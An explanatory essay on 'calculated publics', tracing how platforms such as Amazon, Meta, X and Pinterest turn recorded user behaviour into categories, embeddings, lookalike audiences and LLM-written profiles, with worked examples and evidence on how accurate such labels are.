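# Calculated publics: how platforms classify user behaviour and what the categories do to people and public life

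## What is a calculated public?

A calculated public is a group of people, or a description of one, that an algorithm computes from recorded behaviour. An online shop produces one when it tells a shopper what "customers like you" bought, and a social network produces one when it lists the topics people in a country are talking about. The communication scholar Tarleton Gillespie coined the term in *The Relevance of Algorithms* (2014). Opinion polls, audience ratings and bestseller lists raised some of the same questions long before the web, but private companies now record what hundreds of millions of people do, sort them by that behaviour, and show them some of the results.

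### "Customers like you"

Kate Crawford (2016), in *Can an Algorithm be Agonistic?*, describes a woman buying books before an academic conference. She orders *"Raw Data" Is an Oxymoron*, a collection of essays, and Amazon shows her that customers who bought it also bought a history of spam, a book about the brain sciences and an ethnography of free-software programmers. She wonders what unites these customers, since the books are on quite different topics. When she searches for Evgeny Morozov, a critic of the technology industry, Amazon offers her books by Eric Schmidt and Kevin Kelly, both of whom he has publicly criticised. Some of the buyers presumably admire Schmidt, and others may have wanted to see what Morozov was complaining about, but their purchase records look the same.

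The shopper cannot find out who is in the group, and the other customers cannot know that they are in it. Amazon employees chose a procedure for comparing purchases, and that procedure produced the group. No one at Amazon picked the members, and none of them chose to join. Crawford suspects that even senior Amazon developers could not say exactly how a given group came about, because it shifts as millions of new purchases come in.

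### Gillespie's account

Gillespie was writing about the broad class of procedures that select what a user sees from everything a platform holds. He defines an algorithm loosely, as an encoded procedure that turns input data into a desired output by specified calculations. He treats calculated publics as one consequence of leaving the selection to such procedures.

Gillespie started from the idea of networked publics, which Mizuko Ito, danah boyd and others in his field had already written about. The term covers the communities that people form through social media and the ways the technology shapes how those communities gather and break up. A circle of friends on Facebook is a networked public, and so is a forum for amateur astronomers. People enter one by talking, following or joining, so they have at least a rough idea that they belong to it. In a calculated public, the platform groups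 people. Amazon, as Gillespie puts it, is "invoking and claiming to know a public", and it invites the shopper to feel some affinity with that public, even though the calculation may cover only part of Amazon's customer base.

Gillespie also gives the example of Facebook's privacy settings, which let a user show a post to "friends, and friends of friends". Someone with 200 friends, each of whom has 200 friends, could be addressing as many as 40,000 people. Gillespie observes that this audience did not exist until the user chose the setting, and that only Facebook knows precisely who is in it. Facebook needs little guesswork to assemble the group, since it follows two links in a list of friendships that people declared themselves. Even so, the members did not form the group and could not list who is in it.

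Twitter Trends and Klout go further, because they come with a claim about the public. Twitter, now X, promised that its Trends list would give users a glimpse of what people in their country or region were talking about, but described the criteria only in general terms. Klout, which has since closed, scored people's influence across several social networks. It was easy to grasp what the score was supposed to mean, but only the company could see how it was calculated. Gillespie writes that tools like these approximate a public through its traceable activity and "then report back to them what they care about most".

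A computed group may overlap with the group a user was looking for, approximate it badly, or have nothing to do with it. Gillespie describes friction between the publics that users forge and the publics that algorithms offer them, but he does not develop the point far. Disputes over Trends are probably the clearest example. People who had been discussing a subject intensively, and knew that others were too, did not find it on the list and suspected censorship. In a post for the Social Media Collective, a research blog, Gillespie was less interested in the accusation than in what people thought the list represented when they called it wrong.

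### The comparison with opinion polls

Crawford points out that the *New York Times* bestseller list has long presented a picture of a book-buying public, and that it was never a simple reflection of taste. The newspaper decides which books count as fiction and which as nonfiction, and publishers time their releases and coordinate networks of buyers to get onto the list. Publishers also manipulated Amazon's popularity list. It at first counted free copies as sales, so they arranged large giveaways until Amazon cut the weight of a free copy to about a tenth of a paid one. Crawford calls the readership behind such lists "a calculated public long before Amazon launched". That stretches the term to cover work done by editors as well as by algorithms, but she is right that the manipulation and the undisclosed criteria are old.

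Gillespie compares calculated publics with polls and surveys. A pollster questions perhaps a thousand people and extrapolates to a country. If the sample is random, the margin of error is about three percentage points, and most of the technical difficulty lies in getting a sample random enough for that figure to hold. A platform can often skip sampling and count all its users, sometimes hundreds of millions of people, though it can't count anyone else. It also records what people do, while older measures relied on what people reported. Gillespie notes that families in the Nielsen television ratings used to overstate how much public television they watched.

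Gillespie's main concern is that the intention behind these representations is "by no means actuarial". An actuary's tables have to be right about the people they cover, or the insurer loses money. A platform's list has to keep people on the site or sell them something, and it can do that while describing them poorly. Gillespie also says of search engines that no independent measure exists of which results are "actually" the most relevant, so engineers adjust the algorithm until the results look right to them. There seems to be no independent measure of "what the country is talking about" either, since no event tests a Trends list the way an election tests a poll.

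The contrast makes polls look somewhat better than they are, since newspapers and parties also commission them for their own reasons and choose the questions. But it explains how a platform can count correctly and still give a false impression, as happened in one of Crawford's cases. After the bombing of the Boston Marathon in April 2013, users of the discussion site Reddit set up a forum to identify the bombers from photographs, and at its peak 85,000 people were following it. Somebody suggested that one suspect resembled a missing university student. Hundreds of users voted the suggestion up, it became the leading theory, and within an hour news organisations were naming the student, who had nothing to do with the attack. A reader who looked only at the ranking would have concluded that Reddit's users agreed. Crawford read what was left of the threads and found users disputing the resemblance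 and calling the whole thing a witch hunt. The votes were real, but the ranking showed only the support for the theory and not the argument about it.

Gillespie proposes three questions about any such picture of the public. What does the provider gain by characterising the public this way, and how does that affect what it looks for? Whom does it measure, and whom does it leave out? Do these technologies help create the publics that providers claim to measure?

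His chapter has good evidence about who is left out. In 2009 more than 57,000 gay-friendly books suddenly vanished from Amazon's sales lists because somebody had accidentally categorised them as "adult". The mistake revealed that Amazon's bestseller calculation ignored adult books. Until then, customers had no reason to suspect that some purchases did not count. Twitter likewise left profanity in people's tweets but excluded it from the calculation of Trends.

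Whether the measure creates the group is harder to settle and varies by case. Facebook plainly creates the audience of "friends of friends". But people were already discussing a topic before Trends listed it, so showing that Trends created a group would require evidence that the list changed what they said next.

Gillespie thought these questions would matter more as people came to accept the results as knowledge. If Amazon can describe what teenagers are like, institutions that regulate teenagers can cite its description. He also worried about scholars, who were eagerly turning to the same data, and warned that computational methods "are not barometers of the social". Researchers have continued to compute publics. A recent example, *Longitudinal Relational Publics and their Discursive Overlap with Issue Publics* (2026), starts from the accounts that about 1.2 million Twitter/X users follow,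 links those users to voter records, and identifies publics as clusters of content creators with similar audiences. The paper presents this as one of several ways to find such publics, not the definitive one. Another method might well find different publics among the same users. This caveat, which a Trends list lacks, answers part of Gillespie's worry.

### Grindr and the sex-offender search

On 13 April 2011 Mike Ananny, then a postdoctoral scholar at Microsoft Research, was installing Grindr, an app that gay and bisexual men use to find others nearby. Google's app store for Android phones listed "related" and "relevant" apps underneath. The first app listed was Sex Offender Search, an app for finding registered sex offenders in the neighbourhood.

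In *The curious connection between apps for gay men and sex offenders* (2011), Ananny considered several explanations for the link. Perhaps many people had downloaded both apps, but he thought this unlikely because their intended audiences were so different. A human curator might have paired them, in which case the link would have reflected the curator's views more than the apps themselves. The store filed Grindr under "Social" and the other app under "Lifestyle", and the system might have treated those categories as close, but this would not explain why it linked these two apps out of the many in each category. Or the store might have matched words in the descriptions. The only relevant word he found in both was "sex", which also appeared in the description of a marine biology app. He could not confirm any of these explanations because Google did not publish how it made the links. According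 to Gillespie, even the store's operators could not easily explain this one.

Each explanation would give the link a different meaning. The link meant nothing if the software had failed, and reflected a crude method if the software had matched a single word. Gillespie raises a more uncomfortable possibility, that the system had picked up an association between homosexuality and predation which people really do make. Mary Gray, responding to Ananny, suggested examining that "cultural algorithm" as well as Google's. Gillespie compares the link with an insulting suggestion whose cause was known. Google once answered a search for "she invented" by asking whether the user meant "he invented", because "he" came before "invented" far more often across the web and the software treated "she" as a typing error. Nobody could say what the Grindr link reflected, and a user saw the same two icons side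 by side whichever explanation was true.

Ananny imagined how two users might react to the link between Grindr and a sex-offender app. A man who has told nobody that he is attracted to men goes to download Grindr, sees the link, and either decides not to download it or begins to believe that the two really are connected. A person downloading the sex-offender app sees Grindr in the list and takes it as confirming a prejudice about gay men. Ananny did not show that anyone reacted in either way. He argues that people tend to take a store's listings as neutral, and so may read a machine-made association as evidence about human behaviour.

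### Inferred categories and pictures of a public

The phrase "customers like you" conflates an inferred category with a picture of a public. An inferred category is a label or score that a system assigns to a person based on their behaviour, and that the person often never sees. A picture of a public is a portrayal of a group that a platform shows to everyone, such as a Trends list or a bestseller chart. An inferred category can affect people who don't know it exists, for example by influencing which job advertisements reach them. A picture of a public has an effect only if people see and believe it, but it can then mislead even those whose behaviour never went into it. Evidence about one is therefore weak evidence about the other. Finding that most advertising labels were wrong, for example, would not show whether Trends lists mislead anybody.

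Gillespie used "calculated publics" mainly to mean pictures of the public. The abstract of a talk he gave at MIT describes them as "algorithmically produced snapshots" of the public around us and its concerns. His chapter discusses the classification of individuals separately, using the term "shadow bodies", which he borrows from Ellen Balka and Susan Leigh Star, for the partial versions of people that information systems build out of whatever they can record. The company behind Hunch.com boasted that it could know a user's preferences with 80 to 85 per cent accuracy from five answers, and Gillespie was struck that it considered this good enough.

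Later writers have widened the term to include the categories themselves. *To Tango or to Disentangle?* (Mwesigwa, DeVeaux and Vaghela, 2026) describes calculated publics as "how classifications of user behavior become socially meaningful", which covers hidden labels as well as published lists. Paolo Gerbaudo takes a similar approach in *TikTok and the algorithmic transformation of social media publics*, using the term "clustered publics". He argues that older social networks brought people together through explicit connections, whereas TikTok groups them statistically by their past behaviour and their similarity to one another. The wider usage is reasonable because a person may work out a hidden category from the advertisements it brings and then change in response, which is the start of what the philosopher Ian Hacking called a looping effect.

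Calculated publics differ from "algorithmic publics" and "engineered publics". Angèle Christin's term "algorithmic publics" refers to the ideas of a readership that journalists form when they interpret audience figures, as Shira Zilberstein (2021) explains in *What Does A 'Click' Count For?*. Christin found that journalists in New York newsrooms saw a segmented market, while those in Paris, using the same software, saw a body of citizens. Zeynep Tufekci's *Engineering the public* (2014) describes "engineered publics", which political campaigns and the owners of data deliberately steer, using modelling, behavioural science and live experiments to influence what people see and do.

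## How does a platform turn behaviour into categories?

Large platforms follow broadly similar steps to turn behaviour into categories. They log what people do and condense the log into features, the numbers and lists a model takes as input. The model outputs scores, and the platform applies a threshold or a ranking to those scores to assign people to groups. The groups are then used to select what a feed or an advertiser shows to whom.

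Ines, an invented user, opens a video app one evening. She watches a video about baking bread to the end and gives up on a bicycle repair video after a minute. She watches half of a video about photographing the night sky and presses "like". She scrolls past everything else.

### From signals to scores

The app records each of these acts as a behavioural signal. It also records which videos she scrolled past, if its engineers thought that worth storing. *COFFEE* (Roychowdhury, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests which kinds of event to include in the histories used by Meta's advertising models, how far back those histories should reach and how much detail to keep about each event. Ines's history can include advertisements that she merely saw. In the paper's tests, adding richer records of the advertisements shown to people improved click prediction by 0.56 per cent on AUC, a standard measure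 of how well a model ranks likely clicks above unlikely ones.

Conversations with chatbots are a recent addition to the behaviour that platforms classify. Meta (2025) announced that from 16 December 2025, in most regions, it would use people's text and voice exchanges with its AI features to choose the posts and advertisements they see. If Ines chats about hiking, Meta may conclude that she is interested in it and show her hiking groups or advertisements for boots, as it would if she had liked a hiking page. The company says it does not use conversations about health, religion, political views, sexual orientation and a few other topics to show people advertisements, but this commitment does not mention recommended posts. Nusca (2025) reported that users cannot opt out of the personalisation.

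Engineers then condense the log. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Mosaic*, describe how Meta does this. Some of Meta's models use counts, such as the number of likes, comments or shares over the past 1, 7 and 28 days. One example in the paper is a person who averages 12 likes a day and is on a phone 80 per cent of the time. Other models use the actions in order, because totals would hide a pattern such as someone watching mixed martial arts, then wrestling, then jiu-jitsu. Ines's like for the night-sky video would add one to each of her 1-, 7- and 28-day like counts. It would also add an entry to her sequence, including how long she watched.

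A model takes these features and outputs predictions. X (2026) has published the code that ranks its "For You" feed, most recently in May. For each candidate post, the model estimates the probability that the user will take each of fifteen actions. They include liking, replying, reposting and following the author, but also muting or blocking the author and reporting the post. The software multiplies each probability by a weight, which is negative for actions like blocking, and adds up the results:

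$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i \, P(\text{action}_i)$$

The posts with the highest scores go into the feed after some filtering and adjustment. Pinterest, where people save images to collections, does much the same. Its models predict saves, clicks, shares and hides, according to *PinFM* (2025), and *TransAct V2* (2025) describes the final score as a weighted sum of such predictions.

X's description gives the formula without the weights, but Twitter's 2023 code included some. A like counted for half a retweet and a reply for 27 retweets, according to *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm* by CSMaP, a research centre at New York University. Suppose Ines has a 30 per cent chance of liking a photograph of a loaf and a 0.1 per cent chance of replying to it. She has a 2 per cent chance of liking an argument about flour and the same chance of replying to it. Ignoring all other actions,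 the photograph scores 0.5 × 0.30 + 27 × 0.001 = 0.177, and the argument scores 0.5 × 0.02 + 27 × 0.02 = 0.55. The argument goes higher in her feed, although she is fifteen times as likely to like the photograph. If a reply counted for the same as a retweet, the photograph would rank higher, with 0.151 to the argument's 0.03.

X writes that it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature" and uses a model to determine relevance from people's history of engagement. This claim is about the model's inputs; people still had to choose the fifteen actions and decide how much weight to give a reply.

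The platform also chooses which outcome a model predicts, and it can change that choice. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) acknowledges that likes and watch time are noisy signs of what people care about. Facebook now asks randomly chosen viewers to rate how well a video matches their interests, on a scale of 1 to 5, and trains a small additional model on the answers to estimate the probability that a given user would be satisfied with a given video. Videos with a high estimate get a modest boost. The log of Ines's evening would be the same as before, but part of her score would now be a prediction of how she would answer the survey.

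### A worked example of collaborative filtering

Collaborative filtering recommends things to a person based on what people with similar records did. In its simplest form, it needs no description of the people or the things. LinkedIn's feed used it alongside lists of trending posts and several other methods, according to *Large Scale Retrieval for the LinkedIn Feed using Causal Language Models* (2025). PPC Land's *LinkedIn rebuilds its feed from scratch with LLMs and GPU-powered ranking* (2026) reports that the company has since replaced these separate systems with one built around language models, but collaborative filtering is the easiest method to follow by hand.

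Suppose the app has four users and five videos, and enters a 1 whenever someone watched a video for at least a minute.

| | Bread | Bicycles | Night sky | Piano tuning | Football |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Omar | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ruth | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Carl | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Cosine similarity measures how alike two rows are:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

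When the rows contain only ones and zeros, the top of the fraction is the number of videos both people watched. The bottom is the square root of the product of their individual totals. Identical rows score 1, and rows with nothing in common score 0.

- Ines and Omar: 3/√(3 × 4) = 0.87
- Ines and Ruth: 2/√(3 × 3) = 0.67
- Ines and Carl: 1/√(3 × 2) = 0.41
- Omar and Ruth: 3/√(4 × 3) = 0.87
- Omar and Carl: 1/√(4 × 2) = 0.35
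- Ruth and Carl: 0

If the engineers set the threshold at 0.6, "people like Ines" are Omar and Ruth. Both watched the video about piano tuning, so the app recommends it to her. The calculation uses only the overlaps in the table. An observer might describe the three as patient people who enjoy looking after things, and that might be true, but the description is not part of the calculation, and nobody at the company had to think of it.

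The group also depends on which user it is centred on and on the threshold for inclusion. At a threshold of 0.7, Ruth drops out of Ines's group but stays in Omar's. At 0.4, Carl joins Ines's group, which adds football to it.

Changing the rule about what to log has a larger effect. Suppose the engineers count only the videos that people watched to the end, and that Omar, Ruth and Carl finished everything they started. Ines finished only the one about bread, so her row shrinks to a single 1. Her similarity to Omar falls to 1/√(1 × 4) = 0.50 and her similarity to Ruth to 0, while her similarity to Carl rises to 1/√(1 × 2) = 0.71. With the threshold back at 0.6, Carl is now the only person the app counts as similar to Ines, so it offers her football, even though she did nothing differently that evening.

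### Interests with names

Older systems started from predefined categories, such as demographic groups or film genres (*Offline Reasoning for Efficient Recommendation*, 2026). Advertising platforms still sell access to people under named interests of this kind. Rijo's *Explaining Taste Graph* (2026), which draws largely on a 2017 account by Pinterest's engineers, describes how the company assigns these interests.

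Pinterest's software gathers the text around each image, including its title and the names of the boards (collections) to which people saved it. It looks up the words in a dictionary, which at the time held roughly 3 million English terms. A model scores the matching terms and keeps the best 25. The software assigns these terms as interests to the people who saved the image, giving more weight to recent and frequent saves. If Ines saved a dozen pictures of loaves, the software would record an interest in bread baking and gradually give it less weight after she stopped.

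People shape this process at many points. Users supply some of the vocabulary when they title their boards. Crowdworkers judged whether a word was relevant to an image, and their answers trained the model. The engineers settled on 25 labels because fewer than 10 gave too little signal and more than 25 took too many resources to serve. Pinterest also decided which interests advertisers could pay to target, and in September 2017 raised the number from about 400 to more than 5,000.

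A platform can also change its list of categories. Meta has combined some of its advertising interests into groupings, according to *Version 24.0*, a changelog for developers. Campaigns that still used the discontinued options were due to stop running by 15 January 2026. Someone Meta had placed in a narrow interest could be moved to a wider one without clicking on anything.

### Lookalike audiences

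Advertisers who cannot describe the people they want to reach can supply examples. The advertiser uploads a list of people, called the seed, and a model finds users it rates as similar, who form a lookalike audience. Suppose a bicycle shop uploads the email addresses of 500 customers. According to Meta's developer documentation, *Lookalike Audiences*, a seed needs at least 100 people. Meta finds the people in a country who most resemble the seed, and updates the audience every three days while it belongs to a set of advertisements. The shop can ask for the top 1 per cent for a closer match, the top 5 per cent to reach more people, or another figure up to 20 per cent.

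In a country with 20 million users, a 1 per cent audience contains 200,000 people and a 5 per cent audience contains a million. If Ines ranks 300,000th in similarity to the shop's customers, she is in the wider audience but not the narrower one, so whether she is included depends on how many people the shop wants to reach. Because the threshold is a share of the population rather than a level of resemblance, the narrowest standard audience would contain 200,000 people even if only 20,000 in the country were much like the shop's customers.

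The permitted range for lookalike audiences varies by company. Rijo (2026) reports in *Explaining actalike* that Pinterest stops at 10 per cent and Google offers a choice of 2.5, 5 or 10 per cent. LinkedIn dropped lookalike audiences in February 2024. These differences suggest that the limits are product decisions rather than natural boundaries between similar and dissimilar people.

Advertisers can give each person in the seed a value, so that the model favours people who resemble the most valuable customers. In Meta's sample data, one person has a value of 140 and another 0.9. Advertisers can also use the people who responded to their earlier advertisements as the seed, and Meta then trains a prediction model on up to 180 days of those responses.

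A platform can build a lookalike audience without anyone knowing what its members have in common. Meta warns that even if the people in the seed list used to build the audience share a gender or a region, the lookalikes may not. Its documentation includes a sample audience named "Boys Apparel_lookalike_US_Similarity", which contains about 1.8 million people. The name describes the seed list rather than the people in the audience.

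### Positions in an embedding

The worked example compared people across five columns. A platform with billions of items would need billions of columns, nearly all of them empty for any one person, so engineers train models to compress each row into a much shorter list of numbers. This list, called an embedding, places a user or an item near others with similar behaviour, without a label for what they share. An older example comes from Hunch, the company that claimed to know people's preferences from five answers. It stored 50 numbers per person and called them a Taste Fingerprint, according to Rijo.

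Many platforms, including X and Pinterest, compute embeddings with a two-tower model. One half turns a user's features into a list of numbers, and the other half does the same for each item. Training adjusts both halves until users' lists are close to the lists of the items they engaged with. To compare Ines with a video, the system multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. If each list had only two numbers, Ines might be at (0.8, 0.6), the piano-tuning video at (0.6, 0.8) and the football video at (0.8, −0.6). She scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 with the piano video and 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28 with the football video. Training gives each number whatever value helps the model predict engagement, and neither number stands for music or sport.

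Fan, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Synergizing Implicit and Explicit User Interests*, found that a single list let a person's main interests drown out the minor ones, so they had Pinterest's system sort each user's recent activity into seven clusters and compute a separate embedding for each. Seven worked best of the numbers they tried, raising saves on the home feed by 0.86 per cent, while four or two clusters lowered them slightly. When they let the number vary from person to person, saves were 0.12 per cent lower than with a fixed number, so they kept it fixed. Pinterest treats its users as having seven interests because that produced more saves, even if a particular user has more or fewer.

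The same system also searches for images under topics that users chose to follow. The images it retrieved for the chosen topics and for the computed clusters overlapped by only 3.2 per cent on average. This is weaker evidence of a difference than it seems, since two searches for bread in a collection of billions of images could easily return different pictures. The results for one user, which the researchers examined, are better evidence. The researchers had to label the clusters by hand after looking at the retrieved images. The cluster they labelled "beauty" ranged from make-up to the storage of cosmetics. The one they labelled "photography" was much narrower, with a theme they described as "candid youthful moments and lifestyle", which is unlikely to appear in any list of interests that an advertiser could browse.

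Platforms reuse such embeddings in many systems. Zheng and colleagues write that when Meta improves how it represents users, the gains can carry over to retrieval, ranking and integrity tasks (the enforcement of its rules). *Decoupled Entity Representation Learning for Pinterest Ads Ranking* (2025) reports that Pinterest feeds regularly refreshed embeddings to the models that choose advertisements and predict clicks and purchases. Mistakes presumably carry over too. An embedding that misrepresents Ines could affect several systems at once, and none of the teams that run them would see a wrong label.

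### Profiles written by language models

Engineers have also begun using language models to describe users in words. *When LLM-Based User Profiling Adds Value in Production Streaming Recommendation* (2026) contrasts these written summaries with the usual numerical ones and mentions work that keeps separate summaries of a person's short-term and long-term preferences.

*LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account, describing such a system that its authors built at Google for a video platform with billions of users. One of its methods represents each video by weighted words and two-word phrases from its title, description and similar text. The software goes through a person's history in order and uses cosine similarity to compare each video with the existing clusters. If the nearest cluster is similar enough, the software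 adds the video to it; otherwise, it starts a new cluster. It then drops clusters with too few videos and gives a language model the titles of a few videos from each remaining cluster. For each cluster, the model writes a short label for the interest, a reason, and three related topics that might be new to the person.

Running a large model for everyone would cost too much, so Google trained a small one to imitate it. A safety filter screens the output, and the platform stores the profile for the person's later visits. On each request, the system picks one existing interest and one new topic at random and looks for videos that match. In a live test lasting over 30 days, this method raised watch time by 0.04 per cent, a small but statistically significant gain over a system Google had already tuned heavily.

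The labels were more or less specific depending on how the engineers arranged the input. The model wrote "bengali tv shows" when given one person's videos as a plain list of titles, but named individual serials when the same history was grouped into clusters. In the live test, the engineers grouped videos by how they looked and sounded, although they write in the paper that such clusters "lack semantic meaning". The language model then wrote a topic for each group, whether or not the videos had been grouped by topic.

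*Fine-Tuned LLM as a Complementary Predictor Improving Ads System* (2026) prints the full prompt given to a language model used in advertising. The prompt lists a person's gender and age, searches on the platform and elsewhere, web pages visited, favourite brands, and past purchases or other responses to advertisements. From this, the model has to identify the person's interests and name the one advertiser they are most likely to respond to. The engineers tell the model in plain English to rely mainly on recent data, cover the dominant interests and avoid duplicates.

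*LinkedIn explains its improved content recommendation system* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes a model that summarises each member's profile and posting history, then scores posts from strangers against that summary. The model compares topic, location, job title, company, industry, seniority and education. LinkedIn's engineers chose these headings, which any member would recognise from a CV.

### What changes without names

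Platforms still use named interests, but these have less effect than they used to. Pinterest has kept its vocabulary of interests for advertisers, as Rijo notes, while its retrieval system now uses embeddings. At Meta, the interests an advertiser selects no longer strictly limit who sees the advertisement. Jon Loomer makes this point in the title of his blog post for advertisers, *Detailed Targeting Is Mostly a Suggestion (And Other Updates)*.

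A person can check a named category. If a settings page lists "bicycle repair" among Ines's interests, she can see that the platform has given too much weight to one abandoned video and ask it to remove the entry. An embedding may contain the same mistake, spread over many numbers that also reflect everything else she did. The company could show her the numbers, but she couldn't interpret (0.8, 0.6), because it has meaning only in relation to everyone else's position and the current version of the model. She could try to infer her position from her feed, much as Pinterest's researchers inferred theirs from the retrieved images, but they knew which images came from which cluster.

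Embeddings also make rules harder to apply. Since September 2025, Meta has been blocking audiences that suggest a health condition, such as arthritis, or a financial status, such as high income. Meta can detect such an audience if its name includes a word like "arthritis". But an embedding may also place people with arthritis close together because they watch similar videos, without any label identifying the condition.

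The system of named terms was never very open either. Pinterest didn't show its users the 3 million terms or their weights, and a fixed vocabulary puts people in categories that may fit them badly. An embedding can describe Ines in more detail than "bread baking" does, but she can't read that description, whether or not it is accurate.

Profiles written by language models could restore some of that. In Google's system, the written interests guide the search for videos, so if Ines could cross one out, her recommendations should change. Wang and colleagues leave that for future work.

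## How accurate are the categories, and do people recognise themselves in them?

Ines might find the label "bicycle repair" on her settings page after abandoning one video. The label could be accurate in three senses. It could match a fact about her, for example if she repairs bicycles. It could match how she describes herself, if she would say that bicycle repair interests her. Or it could help the platform predict what she does, if people with the label click on advertisements for tools more often than people without it.

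A label can predict behaviour well and still be false. Perhaps Ines opened the video because her brother's bicycle chain had snapped, and the next day she clicked on an advertisement for a chain tool to buy him one. She doesn't repair bicycles and wouldn't say they interest her, but the label predicted the click. Since platforms train their models mainly to predict behaviour, engineers have little reason to correct a false label that predicts it well.

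Advertisers sometimes treat an interest category as a fact about a person. ClinLife, a clinical trial company in Germany, advertised on Facebook to people with interests such as "Type 2 diabetes mellitus". Its representative told the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* that the company assumed people tagged with an interest in a disease also had it, according to The Markup's *Facebook Says It's Dropped "Sensitive" Ad Targeting Categories* (2022). Facebook had said that it assigned these interests from activity such as liking pages and clicking on advertisements, not from medical histories. A nurse or a patient's daughter could therefore easily have the same tag.

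### A worked example with a rare trait

How often ClinLife's assumption holds depends on how common the disease is. Suppose a platform has 10,000 users and 5 per cent of them have the disease. A classifier correctly flags 80 per cent of the people who have it and wrongly flags 10 per cent of those who don't.

- Of the 500 people with the illness, it flags 400.
- Of the 9,500 people without it, it flags 950.

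$$\frac{400}{400 + 950} \approx 0.30$$

Only about 30 per cent of the people flagged have the illness. If half the users had it and the error rates stayed the same, the figure would be 89 per cent. The classifier correctly classifies 89.5 per cent of all users, whereas a program that flagged nobody would correctly classify about 95 per cent.

An advertiser might still find the label useful. Suppose 2 per cent of people with the illness and 0.2 per cent of everyone else click on an advertisement for a trial. Showing it to the 1,350 flagged users brings about 10 clicks, compared with about 4 from the same number of users picked at random. The label therefore multiplies the advertiser's clicks by about two and a half, even though it is wrong about 70 per cent of the people who carry it.

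### Checks against known facts

Corpus and Koenecke (2026) point out in *Into the Unknown* that platforms don't publish the accuracy of the demographic labels they infer, and that outside audits have reached conflicting results. Researchers have found it easier to test data brokers, which build profiles partly from browsing records and sell them to advertisers. *How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling And Audience Delivery?* (Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield, 2019) compared brokers' labels with what members of a survey panel had said about themselves. The table gives the average share of labels that were correct, next to the share of the population that fits the label anyway.

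| Brokers' label | Correct | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Man aged 25–54 | 24.4% | 26.5% |
| Man | 42.3% | about 50% |
| Aged 18–24 | 10.7% | 10% |
| Aged 25–34 | 25.7% | 18% |
| Aged 35–44 | 32.0% | 18% |
| Interested in travel | 72.8% | 56% |
| Interested in sports | 87.4% | 67% |
| Interested in fitness | 82.1% | 48% |

The sports label has the highest score, but it is only 30 per cent better than chance. The label for people aged 35 to 44 is 77 per cent better than chance and is still wrong about two people in three. The sports label was also easy to get right, because "interested in sports" covered anyone who played, followed or attended any sport, or wanted to read about one.

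The result for gender is odd, since random guessing should be right 50 per cent of the time. Families sharing devices probably explains part of it. The brokers were right 51.4 per cent of the time in households without children and 37.2 per cent in households with them. The chance figures are also somewhat unreliable, because they describe internet users or the general population and not the panel. If the panel had more women than men, labels assigned at random would be right less than 50 per cent of the time.

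Buying platforms, which choose the websites as well as the data, did better. Neumann and colleagues asked six of them to show a charity's advertisement to men aged 25 to 54 in Australia. On average, 59 per cent of the advertisements reached such men, with platforms ranging from 40 to 72 per cent. Neumann and Tucker studied a rarer group, people who make decisions about a company's IT. They found, in *Is first- or third-party audience data more effective*, that brokers' segments did worse than either contextual information or first-hand demographic data.

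The Australian campaign ran in 2016, and the newer evidence is patchier. CommPRO's *Back-to-School Campaigns Risk Major Waste as Report Reveals Critical Data Inaccuracies* (2025) summarises an industry report that put accuracy at 93 per cent for a person's region, 83 per cent for home ownership and 29 per cent for being a political independent. Most American households own their homes, so 83 per cent is less impressive than it looks.

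Truthset, a company that checks marketing data, examined an earlier step, the matching of records to people. It tested nearly a billion records of IP addresses (the numbers that identify an internet connection) from six providers, according to Advanced Television's *Study* (2025). AdExchanger's *APIs FTW, But IPs Are TBD* reports that links from an IP address to an email address were right 16 per cent of the time, and links to a postal address 13 per cent. When a link is wrong, a broker may infer an interest correctly but attach it to the wrong person.

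PPC Land's *IP-based CTV targeting fails 3 in 4 times, Adstra study finds* notes that Truthset sells tools for measuring data quality, so it gains when advertisers worry about bad data. Experian's *How accurate third-party data leads the way for advertisers* promotes the company's own data by citing Truthset's estimate that up to 51 per cent of targeting data is inaccurate. These figures deserve some suspicion, though they point the same way as the academic tests.

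Two recent academic studies looked at individual records. For *Understanding Data Collection, Brokerage, and Spam in the Lead Marketing Ecosystem* (2026), researchers bought 396 records of potential customers, including one they had planted. Two attributes in the planted record were wrong and the rest were right. The researchers suspect that sellers may fill gaps with placeholder values or other brokers' data. *Consumer Beware! Exploring Data Brokers' CCPA Compliance* (2025) describes what brokers sent researchers who requested their data under California's privacy law. Four brokers' inferences were vague, with multiple age ranges or contradictory interests. A profile that lists enough age ranges will include the right one, but readers will learn very little about the person from it.

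Errors and gaps are also more common for some groups than for others. Neumann and Tucker, in *Data Deserts and Black Boxes*, report that richer, more educated and home-owning people are more likely to have accurate profiles. Sapiezynski (2024), who worked on the same research, describes five field tests with 15 brokers in which better-off people were also more likely to have a profile. Google Ads labels people "unknown" when it cannot infer their gender, and advertisers can target the men and women it has labelled but not this group. Corpus and Koenecke write that people without labels are more likely to be non-binary or to have left few traces online, which is associated with lower socioeconomic status. An audit that checks only existing labels leaves these people out.

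### What Facebook users made of their categories

The best-known evidence on whether people recognise themselves in the categories is a Pew Research Center survey from September 2018, now eight years old. Pew asked a nationally representative sample of 963 American adults with Facebook accounts to log in, open a page called "Your ad preferences" and answer questions about the categories Facebook listed there. The researchers relied on these answers and had no access to the accounts.

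*Facebook Algorithms and Personal Data* (Hitlin, Rainie and Olmstead, 2019) reports that 74 per cent of users had not known that Facebook kept a list of categories for them. When asked how well the list reflected their interests, 59 per cent said very or somewhat accurately, and 27 per cent said not very or not at all accurately. Most of the others had no categories to judge, so the split among users who had a list was roughly 67 to 31. Only 13 per cent of all users chose "very accurately", and a person can honestly call a list "somewhat" accurate when several entries are wrong.

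Facebook had given a political label to 51 per cent of the users. Of these, 73 per cent called it accurate and 27 per cent inaccurate. Facebook had sorted people into liberals, conservatives and moderates in roughly equal numbers, so random labels would have matched people's views about a third of the time. By that standard the labels were fairly good, even if some people who answered "somewhat accurate" were being generous. Self-described moderates rejected their label most often, at 36 per cent, compared with 25 per cent of conservatives and 20 per cent of liberals.

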